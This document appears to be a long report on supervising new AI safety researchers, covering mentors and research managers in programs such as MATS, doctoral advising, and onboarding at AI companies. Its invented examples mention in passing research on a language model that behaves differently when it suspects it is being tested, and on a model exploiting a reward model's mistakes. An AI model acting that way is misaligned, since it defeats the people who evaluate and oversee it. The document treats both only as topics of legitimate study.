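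Halfway through the program, mentors rated their fellows' taste at 7.2 on average. They rated it only once, so the ratings cannot show whether it improved. The mentors had also helped make the choices they were judging.

A better measure would be a test, given at the start and end of the program, in which fellows predict the results of unpublished experiments or choose which of several experimental designs would settle a question. People on the waiting list could take the same tests for comparison. MATS already gives applicants a test of research taste, so it would mainly need a second version of similar difficulty.

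### Signs that the teaching is failing

Deference can look like good progress, because meetings are pleasant and the fellow carries out every suggestion. One warning sign is that the mentor cannot remember the last time the fellow changed the mentor's mind. The Glasgow team trusted the Moscow physicist enough to spend three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left with them, before he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They kept trusting him, and their trust turned out to be justified. A fellow who trusted a mistaken mentor as much could lose a quarter of a 12-week program in the same way.

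Some fellows ask for approval before every small step, which is a problem when they never propose an answer of their own. The mentor can ask what they would do if nobody were available until Friday, then let them do it unless it would waste more than a day or two. Mentors should not discourage questions, though, since Perez wants people to communicate more than seems necessary and to ask for help quickly when they are stuck.

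Vague praise gives fellows nothing to compare with their predictions. Some mentors give it out of kindness, others because they have not read the work. A fellow can get a more useful answer by asking which of three experiments the mentor would drop, or what a hostile reviewer would attack first. Asking such questions takes some courage when the mentor's evaluation affects the fellow's future.

Mentors can also be absent without meaning to be. Perez warns that he may take up to a week to answer a message and says that people usually book too few meetings with him, and one of his fellows agreed in a comment. Booking a meeting can help a lot in such cases. But if a mentor repeatedly cancels and does not read updates, a fellow who has had no real feedback for two weeks should tell the program then, while there is still time to find another mentor.

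### Does taste pass on a mentor's prejudices?

In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has mentored for MATS, describes taste as a set of heuristics that is "deeply personal" and shaped by each scientist's preconceptions. If so, a fellow who learns to predict a mentor's answers will also learn the mentor's mistakes. The laser builders passed on a mistake about electrodes in this way. One laboratory shared the equations for the electrodes' shape, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But according to Collins, a British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

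Experienced researchers' tastes also conflict. Nanda says he gets excited by unexpected structure and tends to flinch from messy results. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Olah quotes, thinks a messy field is an opportunity because nobody has yet found the ideas that would simplify it. A fellow who picked up only Nanda's reaction might leave such a field too soon.

Two researchers who responded to Olah's exercises rejected mentors' advice almost entirely. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of his good work began with ideas that everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to their advisors, then admitted that the same argument would apply to his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivor bias.

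The danger is greater for some parts of taste than for others. If a mentor is wrong about what a probe detects, the mentor or the fellow can find out within days. Wrong beliefs about which questions matter may last for years, because evidence comes slowly and the mentor's colleagues often share those beliefs. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he does not have especially strong intuitions about alignment and prefers to try ideas out. That works well when an experiment takes little work and can settle the matter, but an experiment can succeed even if its result is unimportant.

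Mentors should therefore give reasons for their judgments about what is important, and say which of those judgments other good researchers reject. Olah recommends looking for ways one's own research community has been wrong over the last few years, and stating the strongest version of a rival school's view. Fellows can also keep the list of ideas their mentor rated, with the scores. If other people later get good results from several ideas that the mentor gave a 2 or a 3, the fellow has identified a prejudice of the mentor's to avoid adopting.

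## Dividing supervision between mentors and research managers

Reviewing results and criticizing plans can easily fill the two or three hours a week that a mentor spends on each fellow. That leaves little time to check whether the fellow is on schedule, has enough compute, is coping, or has applied for anything after the program. Many cohort programs give this work to research managers.

### Who does what

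The mentor judges whether a question matters, whether a result holds up, and what to try next. The research manager helps the fellow plan, removes obstacles, prepares them for mentor meetings, monitors their welfare and helps with career steps. Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* describes working as a research manager for MATS in London in 2025, mostly during the extension phase. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, sorting out reimbursements and helping with job applications.

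The division is not strict. Holmes also gave feedback on experiments and research direction, under the label "pseudo-mentorship", though most of that guidance came from mentors.

Senior managers oversee the research managers. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), the job starts with leading three or four managers, who together support roughly 20 to 64 fellows. The senior manager meets each manager weekly, tells MATS's directors which fellows and projects are at risk, and refers conflicts to the staff responsible for community health. In London, managers also met every week to discuss difficult cases without naming the fellows.

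### One week for a fellow

In this invented example, a fellow in week five of 12 is studying whether a language model behaves differently when it suspects that someone is testing it.

On Tuesday the fellow meets with the research manager for 30 minutes. Two of the four experiments planned for the week are finished, and the other two have been on hold since Friday because the computing budget ran out. A workshop deadline is four weeks away, and the fellow can't decide whether to add a third model or start writing. The mentor's comments on the last draft came too late to use. The fellow is also sleeping badly after a breakup.

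The manager requests more compute that afternoon. Each finished experiment took three days instead of one, so the manager and the fellow plan fewer for next week. They rephrase the worry about the third model as a question the mentor can answer: what could the paper claim with three models that it can't claim with two? The manager asks whether to raise the late comments with the mentor. The fellow agrees to a mild sentence about them, and the breakup is left out of the notes.

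On Wednesday the manager shows the fellow a short summary, then sends it to the mentor: "Two of the four experiments are done. The other two were waiting for computing, which is now fixed. We need you to decide whether to add a third model or start writing. Comments on drafts help most within two days."

The mentor has read this before Thursday's 30-minute meeting, so they skip the progress report, which might have taken ten minutes. The mentor reads some transcripts and notices that in about a third of them the model mentions being tested only after it has answered. Those remarks are poor evidence that suspicion changed the answer, a problem the manager would probably have missed. The mentor suggests that the fellow recount before doing anything else and leave the third model for later. On Friday the fellow sends the manager the decision, and they move the start of writing to the following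 Wednesday.

### How the role arose at MATS

MATS used to offer optional one-to-one coaching, called Scholar Support, on planning, productivity, careers and communication. The coaches usually met fellows but not mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both fellows were stuck on the same thing, the coaches might not notice that they shared the problem.

In autumn 2023, MATS's program coordinator in London and Ethan Perez tried a different arrangement with Perez's fellows in the extension phase. MATS staff held a compulsory weekly check-in with each fellow and asked four standard questions: how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow's computing needs had changed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. Perez received a weekly report based on the answers. According to Rocket and colleagues, Perez said the notes added "almost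 all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner.

MATS made research management its main form of support that winter, largely because of this pilot with one mentor. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey, 92 percent had met a research manager at least once.

### What fellows and mentors thought it was worth

Rocket and colleagues asked both groups how likely they were to recommend research management, and how large a grant would have been worth the same to them as all their meetings with the manager. They also asked how much research management had increased what people accomplished, and how many productive hours it had added over the ten weeks.

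| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 (mean) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score, from −100 to +100 | +23 | +7 |
| Equivalent grant, median (mean) | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |
| Extra work accomplished, median (mean) | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| Extra productive hours, median (mean) | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Fellows were much less enthusiastic about research management than about MATS as a whole, which they gave +74. The survey's totals imply that only about 15 mentors answered, in which case +7 means that one more mentor answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or below.

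All these figures are guesses, because fellows had to imagine the same ten weeks of winter without a manager. The people asking also worked for the same organization as the manager, whom the fellows had probably come to like. The answers don't match well either, since ten extra hours over ten 40-hour weeks is 2.5 percent more time, not 10 percent. A manager can raise output without adding hours, for instance by talking a fellow out of a useless experiment, but Rocket and colleagues considered the two questions "functionally similar".

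The survey offers little evidence that research managers free mentors to take many more fellows, which would be the most direct way to ease the mentor shortage. A typical fellow took 2 hours of a mentor's week, or 20 hours over the program. The median mentor gained only 4 productive hours in total from research management, and the mean gain was under 9. One reason may be that many mentors would not have done the managers' work themselves, since 57 percent said they would "probably not" have spent the extra time with fellows. These figures suggest that research managers mostly give fellows help they would otherwise have gone without.

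A later MATS hiring post by senior research manager Daniel Filan gives a higher figure. Fellows estimate that they get 18 percent more done on average because of research management. Each manager has about six fellows, and so would add 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 fellows' worth of work, compared with 0.6 at the earlier median of 10 percent. Filan considers it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value, and the post does not give the number of respondents.

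Adding a fellow's worth of work through a manager may not be cheap. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists Berkeley salaries of $130,000 to $180,000 a year, so 12 weeks of a manager's time costs about $30,000 to $41,500. A summer 2026 fellow's stipend and computing came to $27,000, before housing and office space. But unlike another manager, another fellow also needs a mentor. As long as mentors are scarcer than money, even 0.6 of a fellow's worth of work may justify the expense of a manager.

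Satisfaction scores won't show how large an effect research managers have. Pivotal Research reports a net promoter score of 64 for its whole fellowship but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. A program could learn more by randomly assigning half of its fellows to weekly manager meetings and the rest to fortnightly ones. Graders could then compare the fellows' research plans without knowing which group each plan came from.

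### One title, several jobs

Research managers' influence over the research varies widely. At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, they have little. According to CBAI's job posting *Research Manager, AI Safety*, mentors and fellows set the direction and the manager helps them carry it out. Managers spend 70 percent of their time on this and the rest on running the program.

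ERA, which runs fellowships in Cambridge, England, gives managers much more influence. According to its 2025 job notice, *AI Research Managers*, they "direct, shape, and oversee" up to 15 projects, match fellows with mentors, and may mentor some fellows themselves. In Pivotal's winter 2025 fellowship, managers also refined proposals and found mentors. Pivotal has since let mentors choose their fellows, so its managers presumably do less matching, but they still help scope projects.

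At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research manager is a supervisor with formal authority. AISI's *Research Manager* (2025) describes someone who line-manages a team of theorists and machine learning scientists, recruits for it, and supervises outside research funded by the institute. Separate AISI delivery staff remove obstacles and manage risks, which is closer to what a MATS research manager does. Holmes has moved from MATS to AISI and is still called a research manager, but probably does a different job there.

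| | Caseload | Say over research direction | Knowledge expected | Full-time pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 6 fellows | Feedback; mentors lead | Some technical background | $130,000–180,000 (Berkeley) |
| Pivotal | Not stated | Helps scope projects | Ideally, significant research experience in the field | £42,000 (winter 2025) |
| ERA | Up to 15 projects | Shapes projects, may mentor | Strong background in AI safety and governance | $83,000–100,500 |
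| CBAI | Not stated | None | Substantial analytical work of one's own | $100,000–145,000 |
| AISI | A staff team | Leads a team with wide autonomy | In-depth technical expertise | £105,000–145,000 |

Caseloads limit how much time managers can give each fellow. ERA reports that managers in its 2023 fellowship spent 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each fellow: an hour of meetings, half an hour of preparation, and up to three hours of feedback, discussion and chat. At those rates, 15 fellows would take 22.5 to 67.5 hours a week, so a manager with that many could not give all of them the attention that the neediest received. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* sets the load at 10 to 15 fellows, with a weekly meeting for each, but leaves feedback on the work mainly to the fellows' supervisors.

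### Does a research manager need technical depth?

Holmes found that a deep understanding of a project was often unnecessary. It can be enough to discuss "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, asking what comes first, how the collaboration is going and what the fellow is unsure about. But Holmes thinks managers need a broad picture of the field. In the MATS hiring post, managers are stricter and say that being friendly and supportive is not enough without a technical background. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 40 percent of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

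ERA's fellows also disagreed about how much a manager's knowledge of the subject mattered. It changed the direction of some fellows' projects, while others hardly needed it. Most found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with mentors than with managers.

How much technical depth a manager needs depends mostly on how much the mentor does. A manager who can't follow an experiment can still ask what result would change the plan, and will notice if the fellow has no answer, but can't tell whether an answer is good. This limitation is tolerable when a mentor will hear the answer within a few days, but not when the manager is scoping the project before it has a mentor.

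Requiring research managers to have technical depth means hiring from a small pool of researchers. Many of the 16 research managers that ERA lists are active researchers, some of whom could be mentoring or doing more research of their own. Programs with attentive mentors should probably hire more coaches and project managers from other industries, who are outside that pool, and have one or two technical managers for the projects that need them.

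### How the division goes wrong

A fellow with two advisers can get conflicting advice. For example, the mentor might want another baseline while the manager, watching the deadline, wants a draft. The fellow might then do half of each, or follow whichever advice is more convenient. An early sign of conflict is that the next steps in the manager's summary differ from those the mentor remembers agreeing to. The mentor should decide what the research needs, and the manager should say what fits in the remaining time. If the necessary work doesn't fit, all three should meet. ERA's fellows asked for more meetings of this kind, and one reported that they and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project.

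A manager can also end up filling in for an absent mentor, as partly happened to the MATS fellow who wanted a more involved mentor. This helps the fellow but hides the mentor's absence, because a fellow who is getting by may not complain, and the program may then invite the mentor back. The signs are that the mentor never answers summaries and that manager meetings are mostly about which experiment to run. The manager should then tell the senior manager, who can press the mentor or look for another.

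Good summaries may even tempt a busy mentor to cancel check-ins, if the notes provide almost all the value of the meeting. A summary can replace the progress report, but the fellow won't learn research judgment from it.

It is harder to notice when a manager gives too much support and too little criticism, because everyone enjoys the meetings. Holmes had to make a conscious effort to push back, and warns that a manager who is too supportive early on can let a fellow run uninformative experiments. It is a bad sign if the same goal appears three weeks in a row without anyone asking why, or if the manager has never argued against a plan. ERA's fellows did not feel pressured by their managers. Some liked a hands-off approach, but others wanted more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with.

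The most damaging failure is a confidential remark reaching the mentor who evaluates the fellow. MATS originally planned to share summaries only with the fellow's consent, and Holmes removed anything sensitive from notes to mentors. But mentors value research managers partly because managers hear things that fellows don't tell their mentors. One mentor liked having "a check if there's anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me". Another switched from group to individual meetings after a manager passed on fellows' feedback, and the change was probably good for everyone.

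Leaving out names does not protect anyone when a mentor has only two fellows. The manager would be safer showing fellows each summary before sending it, as in the example, and telling them in the first week what must be reported even if they object. If a fellow who used to talk freely starts answering "fine" to everything, the manager should ask whether something got back to the mentor.

### Demand for managers and ways into the job

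In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a substantial bottleneck, after a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS. The job requires some familiarity with the research, management experience and skill with people, and those who care most about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do it well without being great researchers. Kidd runs MATS, which hires research managers itself, but Pivotal, ERA, CBAI and GovAI have also advertised for them, so the demand is real.

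If each of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 had a research manager, and each manager supervised six fellows in each of three cohorts a year, the field would need roughly 110 to 140 managers. With 15 fellows per manager in each cohort, it would need only about 45 to 55, but fellows would get much less of their manager's time.

Research managers have come to the job from various backgrounds. Filan did a doctorate in AI under Stuart Russell and decided against a research career, but missed talking about research. Jeffrey Heninger worked on fusion and taught physics, Avery Griffin had been a MATS fellow, and Holmes spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. MATS asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of management, research, policy work and mentoring. CBAI gives strong candidates a paid test, which may involve commenting on a research proposal or suggesting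 a change to the program.

Some researchers take the job for only a cohort or two. Cameron Tice, who managed technical governance projects at ERA, credits the experience in ERA's *Careers* with the move from applying for fellowships to full-time roles in AI safety. A manager with five research teams can compare five mentors' ways of working in three months, while a fellow would need more than a year to see as many. The manager's own research has to wait, though, and CBAI warns that people who mainly want to build their publication record will not find the job satisfying.

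## Supervising a doctoral student in AI safety

A doctoral advisor usually does the work that cohort programs divide between a mentor and a research manager, and does it for several years. The contact is less intense, but the total is larger. An hour a week for 48 weeks a year comes to 192 hours over a four-year doctorate, while a typical MATS fellow gets about 24 hours.

### What the extra years offer

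A doctoral student has time to recover from a failed project. Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety organization FAR AI, was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2023. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he thinks three to five years of funding is enough to try two or more ambitious, risky research agendas. In a 12-week program, one bad idea can use up all the time. A doctorate is also long enough for students to find out whether their advisor was right about their ideas.

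Doctoral students also learn ordinary good practice, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither a doctorate nor close mentoring.

A university has formal obligations to its students. In its *Supervision* policy, the University of York accepts a "duty of care" to provide supervision that meets their needs. York requires at least eight formal one-to-one meetings a year for full-time students, and monitors whether they happen. Supervisors who have never seen a student through to completion must have an experienced co-supervisor. If a main supervisor leaves, the department should appoint a replacement within a month. Students can ask to change supervisor without giving a reason, though they have no right to choose the new one. Each student also has an advisory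 panel with at least one independent academic, and York asks the panel to consider the student's relationship with the supervisors as well as the research.

These rules set a minimum. Eight meetings a year is one every six or seven weeks, while Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week.

### What a doctorate costs

Someone who quit a technical AI safety doctorate in Germany describes the drawbacks in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*. Students give up several years and often work alone on projects that bring no good news for months. They meet perhaps once a week with a supervisor who may not know their topic well. The writer found the doctorate bad for their mental health, and is less confident that the advice applies outside Germany.

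Pressure to publish can pull students away from safety. According to the same essay, many academics ask whether an idea would make a popular paper, but seldom whether it would reduce any risk. Gleave agrees that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact, but thinks writing for conferences teaches students to persuade machine learning researchers who don't already care about safety.

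Universities also have less computing power than companies and little access to the internals of the most advanced models. The former student often dropped experiments for lack of computing power, but calls these limits a medium-sized problem because academics can test many ideas on small models.

Few advisors work on AI safety. In 2022, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and roughly 25 doctoral students (CHAI, 2022). MATS made nearly five times as many offers for summer 2026 alone as CHAI had doctoral students in 2022.

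### Choosing an advisor

Gleave suggests asking four questions about a possible advisor: how good they are at research, how good they are at mentoring, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much freedom their students have to choose projects. Current students can answer the questions about mentoring and freedom better than the advisor can. Studies of scientific careers give some reason to also consider early-career advisors and smaller groups.

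Doctoral students who join CHAI, a safety center, still have individual advisors with different interests. In *Four New PhD Students at CHAI* (2022), the center announced that Erik Jenner would work under Stuart Russell and was interested in aligning very powerful future systems. Jakub Grudzien would work under Pieter Abbeel and wanted to discover the principles behind intelligence. The faculty listed in CHAI's *Our People* include a professor who studies inequality and healthcare.

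Applicants to SAINTS, York's doctoral training center in AI safety, don't approach supervisors, and the center defines projects after it makes offers, according to the University of York's *Frequently asked questions*. The center plans to train 60 students in yearly cohorts of about 12, the first of which started in September 2024. The doctorate takes four years full-time, and the first six months include a lot of teaching and teamwork. Richard Wilson, a computer scientist, advises on projects and recommends supervisors in AI, as he explains in the University of York's *Meet Professor Richard Wilson* (2025). This admissions process helps applicants who know nobody in the field, but they may have to commit before they know who will supervise them.

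SAINTS is mostly about making sure particular systems are safe to use. One partner, NATS, runs air traffic control and wants help testing and approving AI tools. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, the center's director of operations, Ana MacIntosh, says she is not worried that AI and robots will "run away by themselves". The center covers human oversight, but an applicant whose main worry is losing control of AI should ask which supervisors share that worry.

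In published comments, students speak warmly of their centers but say little about supervision. Prenika Anand, who studies AI and ageism in the first SAINTS cohort, had been there about two months when she praised the interdisciplinary training and how well the group got on (University of York, *Applying for SAINTS CDT*, 2024). An alignment student at STAI CDT, a similar center run by King's College London and Imperial College, joined partly for the chance to collaborate and be mentored within a cohort. The centers published these comments themselves, so the comments are better evidence of why students join than of how good the supervision is.

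Many students will find only a sympathetic advisor in a nearby field. Such an advisor can teach them to predict whether a project will work, but Gleave warns that they will get little practice in judging whether it matters for safety. A commenter on his essay objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and unclear writing, and that almost any job is better preparation than working under an advisor who does poor research. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs, but he had seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become good researchers, perhaps because they also learned from labmates, postdocs and reviewers, or because admissions had picked able people.

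### Agreeing on topics and finding money

Gleave thinks it is fine for a student to work on other people's ideas in the first year or two, even outside safety, in exchange for close feedback. Meanwhile, the student should keep a list of safety ideas and turn the best into one- or two-page proposals, so that they and their advisor can agree on some before the student starts working more independently.

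The student should ask about topics before accepting a place, because a professor may be hiring for a project that a grant has already fixed. According to the University of Bristol's *Supervisory support and engagement* policy, the first supervisory meeting usually takes place within a week of registration and covers the research plan and each supervisor's role. A student at any university can ask for such a meeting, and should find out which topics the advisor would refuse to supervise.

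Outside funding makes it easier to turn down an advisor's project. The best-known fellowship for this purpose is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which pays tuition for five years, plus $40,000 a year for living expenses in the US, UK or Canada and $10,000 for research expenses. Its fellows include Jenner and Stephen Casper. But the Future of Life Institute is not taking applications in fall 2026 while it reconsiders the program, according to its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, which gives no date for reopening.

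Fellows must also pledge to donate half of their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing, even if they work on its safety team. The pledge gives no end date for the donations. With this fellowship, a student who might want such a job would depend less on the advisor but more on the funder's view of AI companies.

SAINTS pays its students' tuition and living costs, so they don't depend on one professor's grant. The stipend was £20,780 in 2025–26, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI*. The center's next competition, for students starting in 2027, was due to open in November or December 2026. A student with independent funding still needs the advisor to approve the thesis and write a good reference.

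### Adding a safety mentor and taking time away

York lets researchers at companies and other institutions serve as co-supervisors, though not as main supervisors. It asks everyone to agree at the start who attends meetings, comments on drafts and passes on information, and to record the agreement. An informal safety mentor has no official role, so a written agreement matters even more. It could simply commit the mentor to an hour every two weeks on one named project. Gleave thinks comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough.

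The two mentors can judge different aspects of a project. Gleave recommends asking safety researchers how it would reduce risk, and other AI researchers whether it is feasible and technically interesting. An outside mentor can also help with careers. In Nature's 2025 survey, 74 percent of doctoral students in the United States said their supervisor was open to their leaving academia, but only 38 percent said the supervisor had useful advice about it (Powell, 2025, *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*).

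Internships and programs can supply what the advisor lacks. SAINTS includes "research exchanges" with its partners, and a student connected with STAI took a fellowship at Talos, an AI governance program, in spring 2025. A 12-week program takes up about 6 percent of a four-year doctorate, but a 6- to 12-month extension takes another 12 to 25 percent. Before leaving, the student should check that their funding and any visa allow it, and that the host will let the work go into the thesis. The best time to go is once the student can run experiments alone, but early enough for what they learn to change the thesis.

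### When two mentors want different papers

In this invented case, a third-year student has found a way to make reward models more accurate. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The advisor, who works in mainstream machine learning, wants a paper showing that the method beats others on standard benchmarks, and the conference deadline is ten weeks away. The student's safety mentor, who works at a nonprofit, wants to know whether a language model trained on these scores learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

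Both papers need the same reward models, which take four weeks to train. The benchmark paper then takes six more weeks, and the safety paper takes twelve.

| Plan | Benchmark paper ready | Safety paper ready | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark paper first | Week 10 | Week 22 | The advisor's next project delays the safety paper |
| Safety paper first | Week 22 | Week 16 | The student misses the deadline, and another group publishes a similar method |
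| One combined paper | Week 22 | Week 22 | The student misses the deadline, and reviewers find the paper unfocused |
| Two-week safety pilot, then benchmark paper | Week 10, if a labmate does two weeks of the work | Week 20 | The student has to share credit |

The pilot is probably the best plan. It covers the first two weeks of the safety work and starts as soon as the reward models are ready, so all three people learn early whether there is a problem to study. If the scores go up while people rate the answers worse, the benchmark paper has to report it, whatever the advisor would prefer, because readers may use the method to train models. That result would also make the advisor's paper more interesting. If the pilot shows no sign of the problem, the safety mentor should reconsider whether the other ten weeks are worth doing.

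The student should ask both mentors to meet, instead of carrying messages between them. The advisor may not know that the pilot takes only two weeks, and the safety mentor may not know about the deadline. If the advisor still refuses, a student who depends on the advisor's grant should probably write the benchmark paper first and get a start date for the safety paper in writing. A student with their own funding can push harder. The safety mentor should be careful about encouraging this, since only the student will suffer if the advisor writes a lukewarm reference.

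If the advisor postpones the safety paper again after week 10, the delays have become a pattern. At York, the student could then talk to the independent panel member in confidence, ask for a safety researcher as co-supervisor, or request a new main supervisor. Changing supervisors in the third year may mean abandoning half-finished work, so it is better to raise the problem after the first broken promise than to wait for more.

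### What surveys show about advising

Nature surveyed 3,785 doctoral students around the world in 2025. About half said they spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor. In an editorial on the results, Nature (2025) reported that 69 percent of the students with less than an hour were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82 percent of those who had more time. The students' most common advice to someone considering a doctorate was to choose a good supervisor.

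More meetings may make students happier, but students who get on well with their supervisor probably also meet more often. Comparing countries suggests that time is only part of the explanation. In India 60 percent of students had at least an hour a week with their supervisor, compared with about 39 percent in the UK, yet 76 percent were satisfied in both countries. Pressure to publish was a main concern for 41 percent of all students but only 24 percent of those in the United States.

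For the University of Michigan's *PhD Students' Views on Faculty Mentoring* (2026), 10,457 of the university's doctoral students rated statements about their main advisor from 1 to 5 between 2020 and 2024. Emotional support averaged 3.99, while academic advising and career development each averaged about 0.23 points lower. Ratings fell only slightly from their high in the second year to their low in the fifth.

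The Michigan researchers emphasize differences between departments. Ratings of mentoring were 0.07 to 0.19 points higher in departments where students less often felt ignored, belittled or isolated than in those where they felt this way most often. The researchers call these ratings "much more" positive, which overstates such a small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey covered only continuing students, so anyone whose advisor had driven them out was missing from the later years. It is good evidence that most students who stay are fairly content with their advisors, but it does not show which kinds of advising work.

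Since 2025, applications to the US National Institutes of Health for biomedical training grants such as the T32 and K12 have had to include a plan for assessing mentors and trainees, according to MICHR's *Advancing CTSA Mentorship Implementation and Evaluation* (2025). MICHR, a health research institute at the University of Michigan, helped review earlier studies of mentoring in such programs and found that few had measured what mentors did. The requirement might help fill that gap, but it will seldom apply to AI safety students, most of whom are in computer science departments and have other funding.

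### Is a doctorate still worth starting?

Someone who applied in December 2026 would typically start in September 2027 and finish a five-year doctorate in 2032. Gleave's case for a doctorate depends on how much time would then be left before AI transforms the world. He thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead, meaning someone who can develop a new agenda and supervise others on it. Spending that long on training looks unattractive if the transformation comes within five years, but much better if it takes ten. For people who want to be strong engineers or run projects, he recommends other routes in either case.

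The opposing view is that five years is too long to prepare for a field that changes this fast. *Do You Really Need a Cryptography PhD in the AI Era?* (2026) warns that other people may solve a student's problem, or make it irrelevant, before the student graduates. Its subject is cryptography, but the risk seems at least as great in AI safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds that AI employers care more about good work than degrees, and that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Gleave, by contrast, notes that most research leads at the large companies do have doctorates. Both observations are weak evidence about the value of a doctorate, because people that able might have succeeded with or without one.

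A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose someone could start a research job now and do one unit of useful work a year until AI replaces them in *T* years. If they instead spend five years on a doctorate, doing *d* units a year, they come out ahead only if they later do more than

(*T* − 5*d*) / (*T* − 5) units a year.

| Years until AI replaces them | If doctoral research is half as useful as the job | If it is 80 percent as useful |
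|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

If AI takes over in ten years, a doctorate has to make someone 20 to 50 percent more productive to be worthwhile, which is plausible. If it takes over in six, the doctorate has to at least double their output in the one year left after they finish. But if their research as a student is as useful as the work they would have done in a job, the field loses nothing, however soon AI takes over. An advisor who lets the student work on safety from the start therefore matters more when time is short. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* accepts that a doctorate purely for building skills looks worse if AI advances very quickly, and that it would be a mistake to start one before checking whether a job is available without it.

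Many applicants have no such job to give up. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people who would start in 2025, says that many people finish programs like MATS without a firm plan, and argues that a doctorate is often better than independent research. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* called a doctorate the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't have one, and noted that students can still do fellowships during the degree. Even the former student who wrote that essay thinks a doctorate can be a reasonable choice for people who have tried and failed to get a job in AI safety.

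Students can also leave. Before starting, the former student planned to reconsider later, did so when the work was going badly, and is glad to have quit. In the example, if doctoral research is half as useful as the job, leaving after two years loses one year's worth of work, while staying for all five and gaining nothing loses two and a half. An advisor can help by scheduling the later review at the start and by promising an honest reference whatever the student decides.

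## Supervising new researchers at AI companies

An employee has less freedom to turn down a project than a doctoral student with outside funding, because the manager who comments on the research also has a say in pay, promotion and dismissal. Some MATS fellows hesitated to tell mentors about their problems when only a place in the program was at stake, and a junior employee with a salary to lose may hesitate more. Managers who want to hear about failures early have to reward people for reporting them, for instance by giving as much credit for a sound experiment that found nothing as for one that worked.

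Research at companies often relies on unreleased models and private code, so an outside mentor cannot check it, and the company may never publish the results. A junior researcher who leaves after two years may therefore have little to show a new employer except a reference from the manager who supervised them.

### Exploring methods and building them into products

In his interviews for MATS, Teichman found two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies. Some people explore whether a new method works. Others build methods into the models that customers use, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

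Putting a research result into a product can add a lot of work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher trains a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5 percent of harmless ones, which could make a good paper. If the product receives 100 million requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful, the filter stops 9,500 harmful requests but also blocks about 500,000 harmless ones, or 53 for every harmful one it stops. Whoever puts it into the product may have to cut false alarms fiftyfold without letting many more harmful requests through, and then persuade the product team that the remaining false alarms are worth it.

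For exploratory work, a newcomer mainly needs research taste and the ability to win colleagues over to a project. For product work, they have to learn a large shared codebase, the tests that other teams rely on, and how to settle trade-offs with those teams. According to MATS, product work takes senior engineering skills that people usually build over years in industry, so companies fill these posts mostly with their own engineers. The person hired for Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* role, for example, is accountable for the safety of the latest Gemini models, and the company looks for experience taking research from concept to product. Outside fellows have a better chance of a research role, especially if they specialize in an area such as evaluating language models.

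Research and product work are moving closer together. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied* announced a group that uses interpretability to make models safer in production. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect a growing share of their Google DeepMind safety team's effort to go into implementing its research. A junior researcher who joins that team to do exploratory research should expect some product work too, and should ask for time to learn the codebase.

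### The first months

In an information session (OpenAI, 2025), Jackie Hehir, who runs OpenAI's residency, and Hart Andrin, a former resident, described how newcomers start. The residency places people from fields such as physics and neuroscience on a research team for six months, though not necessarily a safety team. It replaced two earlier programs in 2022, when OpenAI switched from a curriculum to having residents work on active projects.

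A resident starts with a short project and works closely with a dedicated mentor for 60 to 90 days. That is a third to half of the residency, and a longer period of close mentoring than OpenAI gives recruits who already have an AI background. Repeating an existing evaluation would suit this stage because the resident can compare the result with a known answer.

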